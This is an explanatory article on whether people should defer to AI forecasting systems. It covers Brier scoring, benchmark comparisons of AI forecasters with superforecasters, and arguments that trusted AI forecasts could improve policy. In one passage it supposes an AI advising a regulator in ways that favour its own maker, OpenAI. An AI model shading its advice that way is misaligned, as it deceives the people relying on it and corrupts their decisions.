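# Deferring to AI forecasts on questions one has not studied

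## What would it mean to defer to an AI forecaster?

An AI forecaster is an artificial intelligence system that gives probabilities for future events, such as election results or wars. Deferring to it means adopting its probability because of its source, without judging the question oneself. Most people already do this with weather forecasts. When they hear that the chance of rain is 70%, they take an umbrella without studying a pressure chart. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now forecast political and economic events roughly as well as skilled people do, so people could also start deferring on questions where most have had only a hunch or a newspaper column to rely on.

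In July 2026, Scott Alexander wanted to know the chances of success for a project some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started to end respiratory infections, including the common cold. His essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes how he used a trial offered by FutureSearch to ask its AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and put the chance at 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. He then asked a human superforecaster, who said 5 to 10%, depending on how one interpreted the question's ambiguous wording.

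A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts have been measurably more accurate than most people's over many questions. Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, defines the group in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* by its track record, which puts its members in the top tier in the world. No particular degree or job title is required.

The three answers are close together, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two AI systems and the person drew on much the same public evidence, so they could all have missed the same thing, and nobody will know the outcome before 2040.

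### What goes into the number

Forecasters insist on well-formed questions, which a rule fixed in advance can settle. They call settling a question "resolution". This practice owes much to a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question, which AI Impacts quotes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Someone without special expertise could have resolved it at the end of that year.

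The question about colds is much less precise. It could mean that the total number of colds halves, or that half as many people catch one in a given year, and these can differ if a few people catch most of the colds. In Alexander's account, the question is about colds but the answer is about US respiratory infections, which also include influenza and pneumonia. A reader who is told "7%" may not know which of these events has a 7% chance.

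A further difficulty is that the 7% may partly reflect whether anyone could measure a halving of colds. The explanation that came with the forecast described a chain of requirements that must all hold, and the obstacles to meeting them. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed against them. The project's own plan puts a product on the market in five to seven years at the earliest, and people may not bother with a daily nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. The last obstacle listed was that measurement may be impossible, since the United States does not routinely count colds across its population and the pandemic distorted the years one would compare against. This makes a halving harder to verify but has no bearing on whether it happens. If the system lowered its forecast for this reason, the 7% is partly an estimate of whether a halving could be verified,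 and a person who wanted only the chance that colds halve would be adopting a somewhat different claim.

The number came from a language model running inside a "scaffold", a program that developers build to lead the model through a long research process with instructions, tools and advice on when to start helper copies of itself. Two minutes into Alexander's query, the system had started three helpers and read 16 websites; the finished answer cited 212 sources. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) describes another such system, from the investment firm Bridgewater. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) lists its main parts as a search that the model directs itself, a supervisor that combines several forecasts into one, and a final statistical correction of the probabilities. Someone who defers to "the AI" is therefore deferring to all these parts together, and a change to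 the search or the final correction can change the forecast even if the language model stays the same.

### How forecasts earn a score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the usual way to score forecasts once their questions have resolved. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who was certain and wrong every time.

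Suppose that twenty questions resolve and ten of the events happen. Anna said 50% every time, so each forecast misses by 0.5 and her score is 0.25. She is perfectly calibrated, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely than others. Ben said 90% on ten of the questions, and nine of those events happened. He said 10% on the other ten, and one happened. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but eighteen of his forecasts miss by 0.1 and two miss by 0.9, so his score is (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.09. He and Anna differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

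Clara sorts the questions exactly as Ben did but rounds his numbers to 100% and 0%. Eighteen of her forecasts are perfect and two are completely wrong, so she scores 2/20 = 0.10. Her discrimination equals Ben's, but her calibration is worse. Her overconfidence makes her average score only 0.01 worse than his, though it would do much more harm to someone who had staked his savings on one of the two wrong forecasts.

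The Brier score matters for trust because a forecaster who cares only about the score does best, in expectation, by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is p but states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule. The incentive is weak for rare events, however. Someone who believes 7% expects a score of 0.065 if she says 7% and 0.070 if she says zero.

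It takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. If colds have not halved by 2040, FutureSearch's forecast of 7% will score 0.005 and Preseen's 8.8% will score 0.008. If they have halved, the scores will be 0.86 and 0.83. Either way, we will learn almost nothing about which company has the better system, and a forecaster who had said 20% would not look foolish.

Forecasters also have to be compared with each other on the same questions, because, as Alexander points out, a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the question was whether the sun would rise. His follow-up, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), illustrates how much the subject matters. Anyone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. Professional forecasters beat that by about 0.13 points on the mostly geopolitical questions of the forecasting site Metaculus. In an older study of sports results,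 prediction markets, where the price of bets on an outcome serves as a forecast, beat it by about 0.04. Sports leagues work hard to keep their games uncertain, so the smaller margin need not mean that the bettors were less skilled. Metaculus (2026) therefore compares AI systems with its human forecasters on its own questions, and scores calibration and discrimination as well as overall accuracy.

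### Four things people call deference

Suppose a donor is thinking of giving money to the cold project and has FutureSearch's forecast. She might do at least four things with it, all of which people call "deference."

She might merely consult the AI. She reads its explanation, learns that there are more than 150 types of rhinovirus alone, and lowers her estimate because of that fact. The 7% forecast itself doesn't affect her estimate, since she would have lowered it just as much if she had found the same fact in an encyclopedia.

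Alternatively, she might treat the system's forecast as one piece of evidence alongside her own reasons. Suppose she had thought the chance was 30%. If she gives the two forecasts equal weight, she ends up at 18.5%; if she gives the system's forecast nine times the weight of her own, she ends up at 9.3%. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term "the deference question" for how much weight an authority deserves. He argues that some AI systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they have demonstrated their reliability, so the question arises for them as it does for human experts.

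She might adopt it, and believe 7%. If she would have believed 20% had the system returned 20%, she is adopting the forecast, not weighing it against her own view. Some philosophers defend this as preemption, the idea that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons and not merely add to them. Adopting a forecast also differs from modesty. In the note *Epistemic deference*, Issa Rice remarks that a modest person averages the views of many people, whereas a deferential person can follow a single source, and so may end up far from what her neighbours think. Adoption is deference in the strict sense, and it raises the hardest questions.

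Finally, she might let the system decide, for instance by having it pay out or withhold her donations. This goes well beyond adopting its beliefs, because a probability does not settle what to do. According to the explanation, the project's budget was under $500 million. Someone who thinks halving colds would be worth $10 billion, and who generously assumes that the whole 7% depends on the project, would value the project at $700 million and should support it. Someone who holds the same belief about the future but values the benefit at $5 billion would get $350 million and may well oppose it. Alexander wants to keep forecasts separate from decisions. In his view, an AI asked whether a person should marry someone should give the chance of divorce within five years and leave the decision to the person.

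Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, is more relaxed about handing over decisions. He notes that few people worry about the electrical engineering inside their computers; they leave it to experts, and this has served them well. The comparison holds only in part, because people can see when a badly designed computer fails and return it. A bad forecast about 2040 shows no sign of being wrong for fourteen years, and people may never discover that a decision based on it was bad, since they can't see what the other choice would have brought.

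In practice, weighing a forecast tends to turn into adopting it for people who have no view of their own to weigh it against. The donor could weigh 7% against 30% only because she already had a view. If she had never thought about respiratory viruses before that afternoon, giving the forecast some weight would have been nearly the same as adopting it.

### Questions a person has not studied

A question is unstudied for a person if she has little information or reasoning on it beyond what is public. Whether a nasal spray against colds will reach the market by 2033 is unstudied for nearly everybody except the chemist running the trials. Whether a particular marriage will last is unstudied for everyone except the couple and perhaps their friends, which is why Alexander imagines giving the AI access to texts and emails before it answers. Rice makes the related point that deference seems to require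 not knowing the "full story", because a person who knew all the arguments would be an expert of sorts and could judge for herself.

Many people have firm opinions on questions they haven't studied, such as whether a tariff will raise prices or a ceasefire will hold. If pressed, they could trace these opinions to a headline or to the side their party took. Reading the AI forecaster's explanation helps, but less than it seems to, because the donor's reasons then come from the same system as the number. If the system overlooked something in its 212 sources, the explanation will most likely omit it too.

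Most people have not studied most questions, and it is hard to see how they could. Alexander says that human superforecasters take a few weeks over a question. At two weeks each, a person working on nothing else would finish twenty-six a year, and a single newspaper raises more than that. Hiring a team of professionals would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which nobody spends on an article about a charity. Carl Shulman says in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2024) that people mostly know little about policy because it is not their profession. Even people who follow the news for years may not have studied the questions it covers, since those who follow politics closely, he says, very often do so for the pleasure of having their worldview confirmed.

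Someone who has not studied a question has no considered judgment to give up to a machine, so an AI forecast should be compared with the alternatives, which are a hunch or somebody else's say-so. Gooen notes that many people already take their larger views from a few favourite intellectuals, and he suspects that their influence owes more to marketing than to accuracy. People can still reason about questions they have not studied. Anybody who knows that there has never been a vaccine against the common cold can guess that halving colds by 2040 is unlikely, and will give a probability nearer to 7% than to 50%.

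After artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, AI forecasts could become the default source of belief on such questions. Alexander calls forecasting a possible "opinion layer" of AI, and in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Forethought expects AI eventually to automate the work of finding out what is true. This prospect raises three worries. The first is whether forecasts would stay calibrated, so that events given a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time, on the distant and ill-defined questions that people most want answered. The second is trust. Shulman imagines an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and gets advice that happens to favour OpenAI. She would need a way to check whether the advice was honest. The third is dependence. Forethought warns that people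 have less incentive to reason well when AIs make the decisions that matter. Another Forethought essay adds that an early, imperfect system could be hard to replace with a better one because people would already trust it.

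## How accurate are AI forecasters, and could they far exceed people?

Adopting an AI forecast makes sense only if the forecast is likely to be accurate, and until recently it was not. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts the first results from ForecastBench, a continuing test of human and AI forecasters. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), and the general public scored about 0.121. The best language models scored 0.122 when given a human crowd's forecasts and 0.136 without them, so they did no better than the public.

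By late 2026, the best AI systems had become about as accurate as the best human forecasters in three comparisons, mostly on questions that resolve within months. Each comparison has flaws that could hide a gap in either direction. AI was not far ahead in any of them, and some researchers argue that it never will be, because too much of what remains unpredictable is due to chance.

### How the systems work

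The simplest kind of AI forecaster is a language model with a news search attached. Metaculus runs 65 of these as a benchmark. Each one collects recent news on a question and passes it to a model with about thirty lines of instructions. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. The instructions also include a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The bot does this five times and submits a combined figure.

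Stronger systems do more before and after that step. The company Cassi AI has one of the best, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how it works. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves up-to-date documents, and discards any that are stale or irrelevant. Several language models then each make a forecast, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

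AI forecasters can research a question using obscure sources. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an agent from Preseen worked through Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board for one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel for another. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has an interest in its success.

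Most winning developers then average several forecasts, correct statistically for habitual over- or underconfidence, and cap the probabilities so that the system never gives 0% or 100%. The cap barely lowers the system's score when its forecast is right, but without it, a 0% forecast for an event that then happens would get an infinitely bad score under the logarithmic scoring that Metaculus uses.

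Developers can improve an AI forecaster by testing it repeatedly on past events. They give it only the news available on some earlier date, ask about an event whose outcome is now known, then change the instructions and run the same question again. The Hindustan Times describes this as wiping the bot's memory. People can't practise this way because they can't forget outcomes they already know, such as who won an election. These tests can overstate the system's accuracy, because the model may have seen the outcome in its training data or a later article may slip into the search results. Bot makers warn one another about naive tests of this kind. Some researchers also train the model itself on forecasting questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers.

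It is hard to say how much scaffolding adds. Metaculus' *FutureEval* newsletter estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Winning bots used 1.7 research sources on average, against 1.0 for the others. In a survey of 39 developers, Metaculus found that scaffolding choices matter much more once everybody uses a frontier model. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus' own simple bots finished in the top ten of its bot tournament. But when Metaculus surveyed the makers of that season's bots and tested 33 design features, none had a statistically significant link to the score. One man in Texas built the bot that won the summer's main contest against humans, spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

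### ForecastBench and its two-year-old humans

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics or counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest among the AIs, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15. These results don't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters,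 because a test can miss a real difference, especially when it has few questions.

The benchmark has little data on human forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an independent reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on one day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions at later dates. To compare the two groups on market questions, the Institute measures each forecaster against the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market price scored 0.1003 (lower is better), so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. The difference between those margins, 0.0047, is much smaller than the uncertainty in the human margin alone, which has a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354.

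This method also assumes that beating the market was about as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If market prices have become more accurate since then, which is plausible now that bots trade on them, the same superforecasters would find it harder to beat the market today, and the comparison understates AI forecasters' skill relative to theirs. A change in the mix of questions could have the opposite effect.

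Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison is unfair to the human forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the question, but its main objection is reasonable. The people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue with each other and revise. Experiments in the IARPA tournament found that teams consistently did better than individuals.

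The other problem is that a model can do well on market questions by copying the market price. AI forecasters see the price from ten days before their deadline, as the human forecasters did, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. In an earlier analysis, the Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus calculated how much seeing the market price improves forecasts on ForecastBench, which uses an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. The Institute's own baseline models, many of them now old, typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, while the superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction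 for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each did significantly better than the price when tested individually, without that correction. Testing them individually is defensible because other people had already singled them out.

The donor who wondered about the common cold had no market price to give the system, so a high score for improving on an already good price is weaker evidence about how well it would answer her question than she might assume from the leaderboard. The dataset questions are closer to hers in that they have no market price, and AI systems do even better on them, with 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the Institute's preliminary table. But these questions mostly reward looking up a data series and calculating how often it has moved by a given amount, which is the kind of work that is easiest for machines.

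Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions. One AI system only matched the market, and its written explanations show that it relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low nineties and the AI had fallen below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 92% to 100% on a single decision improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, and regularly forecasting 100% is risky.

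The Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. Until those results are available, "parity" on ForecastBench means matching an extrapolation from forecasts people made in 2024.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval, Metaculus's series of tournaments, avoids that weakness by having people and bots forecast the same questions in the same week. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. It then combined each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared the two.

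The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 59.3%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval or p-value |
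|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for a year, but almost the whole gap disappeared between mid-2025 and early 2026. The small improvement from spring to summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784).

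The professionals still lead when everyone competes individually. In spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. They only tie as a team, probably because they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. Each forecast already reflected some of the group's thinking, so pooling them adds little. The bots worked separately, in a 90-minute window, and gained more from pooling. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

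Pooling does not always help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, because the median of many poor forecasts is also poor. For a person who consults only one AI system, the individual ranking is more relevant than the team results.

In the spring results, the bot team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of questions, but the averages were nearly equal because the bots often won by larger margins.

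### The Metaculus Cup and the trading profits

On September 5th, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reported this as the fall of another domain of human intelligence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted that in July, Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, and the chance of one winning before 2030 at 95%.

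The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, partly because it has only about fifty questions. Only two of the human top ten in the spring Cup were in the top ten again midway through the summer Cup, which suggests that luck decides many of the places. The scoring gives most points to whoever is closest for longest, which rewards forecasting early and updating often. Bots can do this with much less effort than people can. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many of them barely take part. One of Metaculus's simple bots placed 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, ahead of 97% of the field, but it was 33rd of 54 among people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. De Neufville calls such tournaments "exhibition results", even though Preseen did well in one of them.

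Stories about trading profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio there, and Alexander met a founder who said his firm was beating the stock market by 25%. These people chose to share their results, and we don't know how many others lost money with their bots and didn't say so.

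Even if a system's profits are honestly reported and not due to luck, they show only that it is more accurate than the prices it traded at, many of which amateurs set. It may be no more accurate than a professional. Alexander points out that a skilled person might spend hours finding one mispriced bet and can put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. When he asked the man with the $2 million whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the man said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Scored contests in finance are better evidence, and Preseen's bot beat every human in one of them, Metaculus's Market Pulse.

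In July, Alexander's best guess was that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else. A few months later, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI forecasters as able to "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, with more doubt about other kinds. The summer FutureEval results are more consistent with AI forecasters equaling top humans than beating them.

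### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, think AI will not get much further than this. In a passage Alexander quotes, they grant that AI can far outperform people at tasks like chess, where human limitations are severe. They expect forecasting to be different because trained people already make few avoidable mistakes, and most of the remaining error is "irreducible", coming from chance in the events themselves. So they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

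If p now stands for the event's true chance, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Better forecasting can shrink the second term to zero, but it can't reduce the first. Suppose that every event on a list had a true chance of either 9% or 91%. Someone who knew each of these chances exactly would still score 0.082, and the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the market questions in ForecastBench. If those questions were like the ones on this list, the superforecasters could hardly have done better. But a score of 0.083 could equally come from questions that a better-informed forecaster would have called with near certainty, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

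The "true chance" of a war is also hard to define. If a president has already decided to invade in March, the chance is close to 100% for him, while an outsider who has read every newspaper might reasonably say 30%. Her error looks irreducible until someone notices that the army has been moving blood supplies to the border. How much error is irreducible therefore depends on what a forecaster can find out and how much of it she has time to read, and AI systems have their clearest advantage here. De Neufville wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but he changed his mind largely for this reason. He now thinks that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, and he estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

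Older research gives some reason to doubt that people have reached the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only the regular forecasters might have wrongly concluded that their errors were unavoidable. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their prediction is about trained people.

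There is surely a limit to how accurate AI forecasters can become. Weather forecasts become no better than random about 15 days ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere today grow into different weather. More computing power will not help past that point. Politics probably has similar limits, but nobody has equations from which to calculate them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* accepts that social systems are only predictable up to a point and says we don't know where that point is. Weather forecasting also shows that forecasts can improve a lot at shorter ranges despite a hard limit at longer ones.

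Recent trends are weak evidence on whether AI forecasters could far exceed people. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that general models would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Alexander estimated in July that the best AI systems scored about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the professionals, and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would draw level around the new year and be well ahead by the following summer. But gains below the human level can't show whether there is a ceiling at that level, since people who believe in the ceiling also expect AI to improve until it reaches it. FutureEval's results also don't look much like a steady climb, with a flat year, a jump, and then two seasons close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern, but so would someone who thinks AI has only just reached the human level and will keep improving.

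A modest lead for AI seems the most likely outcome. Current systems still make avoidable mistakes: they fail to read some web pages that people can read, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes misapply probability. If they tie with the professionals despite these faults, fixing the faults should put them ahead, unless the best people are already at the limit of what can be predicted. A lead as large as the one AI has in chess is harder to imagine, at least on the questions these tournaments use. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on ForecastBench's market questions, where a perfect score is 0, and some of that remaining error must be due to chance.

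### What would settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor did not put a number on "meaningfully", so both sides could claim that almost any result supports them. A threshold could be set in advance on FutureEval's scale, where a lead of 10 points would mean giving 66% to things that happen when the professionals give 60%. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring 2026, a lead of that size would be clear after one season of 99 questions. A lead of 2 points, or 61% against 60%, would take about 650 questions to detect reliably, which is roughly two years of tournaments at three seasons a year.

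So a sustained lead of 10 points or more on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction, and could do so quickly. If the score stayed within a few points of zero for two years while AI systems kept improving at other work, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right. Alexander's own timetable is similar. He expects a good idea of the answer after one year and a decisive answer after two.

A fair test needs a team of trained people who can talk to each other and update their forecasts, but who don't use language models at all. Top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If better models also make the professionals better, the gap between them could stay at zero forever, even as both become far more accurate than the forecasters of 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people "simple automated tools", which a frontier model is not. It may soon be difficult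 to find professionals willing to work without language models.

The tests already under way are smaller. The next Metaculus Cup runs until January 1st, 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest with about 35 questions that resolve by the end of 2027, in which AI systems can win prizes. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts of political events by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems. Any of these tests could reveal a large AI lead, but they are too small to detect a slight one.

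### Equally accurate and far cheaper

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At the $8 that Alexander paid, $10,000 would buy 1,250 of its forecasts. Even if AI never becomes more accurate, it will still have made professional-level forecasts available for questions on which nobody would have hired a professional.

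Accuracy beyond that of the best human forecasters matters most to those who already have access to them, such as hedge funds and some government agencies. A machine that only matched those forecasters would save these organizations time and money, but they would pay a great deal for one that was slightly more accurate. For a person who had only a hunch or a newspaper column to go on, a machine as accurate as superforecasters would already be a large improvement.

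She does need to know which AI system she is using. The systems that tie with professionals are mostly specialised, with elaborate scaffolds, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. That is a large gap at the recent rate of progress, since the bot team went from a crushing defeat to a near tie in less than a year. Someone who types her question into an ordinary chatbot, without the searches and repeated forecasts, may be getting the accuracy of the earlier bot team that lost badly.

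## What could a society gain from trusted AI forecasts?

A cheap, accurate forecast would help a donor or a voter who had only a hunch to go on. Some writers think governments would also make much better decisions if most people trusted the same estimates. Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI might change society, makes the most detailed case for this in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. His argument is about what future AI systems would be worth if they forecast far better than people do and outsiders had checked their honesty.

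Many political disputes depend on a question of fact that nobody can answer with certainty but that has a best estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a claim is true. According to Shulman, people who find the claim convenient will talk and act as if the chance were 100%, while others will treat it as closer to 0%. People require stronger evidence to accept an inconvenient claim than a convenient one.

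Treating a forecast's probability as 0% or 100% leads to bad decisions. Suppose a government could order a vaccine before its trials finish, when it has a 70% chance of working. The government should probably order it, along with a second vaccine in case the first fails. If the second also has a 70% chance, independent of the first, the chance that at least one works is 91%. An official who treated 70% as 0% would order neither vaccine, while treating it as 100% would make the backup seem unnecessary.

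Experts can't easily supply the missing estimate, because they disagree too. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts held opposite views of how the Cold War was going. Tetlock collected experts' predictions, waited for the outcomes, and found that specialists did barely better than chance. When experts contradict each other, a voter has some excuse for believing whichever one she prefers.

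Shulman imagines newspapers still quoting the two interested parties, but also giving the estimate of a "truth-tracking AI". Anyone could run the same query, so people could easily catch a politician who misreported the answer. This only works if people can check that the system is honest and if AIs built by rivals agree. Meeting those conditions is a large problem.

### COVID-19 with honest advisers

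Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. In the years before it, the people who set budgets could have asked how likely a pandemic was and what it would cost. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If we count the influenza of 1918, the world has had two pandemics on roughly that scale in about a century, which suggests a chance of 2% a year and an expected loss of $200 billion a year. Spending $100 billion a year on prevention, a figure Shulman considers worthwhile, would then break even if it halved the risk. But he acknowledges that specialists already knew the risk was high. A trusted forecast would therefore have added little knowledge, though it might have made inaction more embarrassing.

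When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have tried to keep the news from their superiors because a panic could have hurt their careers. Shulman imagines the same outbreak if China's national leaders had a trusted AI that read the local reports. The leaders ask it how likely the outbreak is to get out of control, cost trillions and damage the party's reputation, and they listen because their own rule is at stake. Local officials ask the AI what the country's interests require of them, and they follow its answer because doing so protects them. A bureaucrat who raises the alarm on his own judgment may lose his job if he is wrong, but his superiors can hardly blame him for following a system they trust.

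In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. With a trusted AI forecaster, the president could have asked how the epidemic would affect his chances of reelection and which decisions would improve them. Shulman expects that the answer would have included overruling the CDC, and that a president who wanted to win would have done so.

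The US government paid in advance for mass production of COVID vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, but Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Officials had good reason to be cautious, because voters would have noticed if they had bought a vaccine that didn't work, but might not have noticed if a working one arrived three months late. A public forecast would have changed this. A minister who bought early could have cited it if the vaccine failed, and one who refused would have had to explain why he ignored the best available estimate.

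The president also wanted a vaccine before the election, so he would have asked what was holding it up. The advice might have been to run challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn sooner whether a vaccine works. Shulman expects a good adviser would also have listed the obstacles in advance, including small ones such as a commission taking the weekend off and deciding three days later than it could have. Later, when many conservatives turned against the vaccines, they could have asked Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's company, and learned that refusing vaccination was killing conservatives in particular and costing their side votes. They might have believed Grok because they would not have suspected it of working for their opponents.

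The example benefits from hindsight. Shulman knows that the vaccines worked and arrived quickly, but a forecaster in early 2020 had to weigh that possibility against a long history of slow vaccine trials. He says that people who understood the new technology expected it to be faster, and that others relied too heavily on the past. Metaculus reminds its simple bots that the world mostly changes slowly. That is sensible advice for most questions, but it would have misled them on this one. Several of the steps also require a system much more capable than one that returns a probability of 7% for $8, because they involve tasks such as finding the official who is delaying a trial.

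### Blame, votes and power

Forecasts that give politicians cover for good decisions could also give them cover for bad ones, so this cover is useful to the public only if the system deserves its reputation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats a claim that a false, AI-generated intelligence report almost started a war with China. The report was not a forecast, but an official who had acted on it could have used the same excuse as Shulman's bureaucrat.

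Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge. He pointed out that the Democrats were sceptical about a rapid vaccine while they were running against Donald Trump, and suggested that they would have asked their own advisers how to slow it down. Shulman replied that most activists, officials and voters would find such sabotage horrible, and that it works only when the public blames the wrong people. If voters could ask an honest AI who had caused a delay, the tactic would backfire. He also said that leaders can benefit from AI without first convincing everyone to trust it. They could use AIs that their own allies built or audited to do the expert work for which no president can find enough trusted staff.

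That reply shows that leaders would use good forecasts, but not that the public would gain. In the vaccine example, the policy that helped the president win also saved lives, but leaders' interests often differ from the public's. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) lists partisan efforts to redraw congressional districts among the year's challenges to American democracy, and a party redrawing districts would also pay for accurate forecasts. So the public benefit depends heavily on whether voters use forecasts too.

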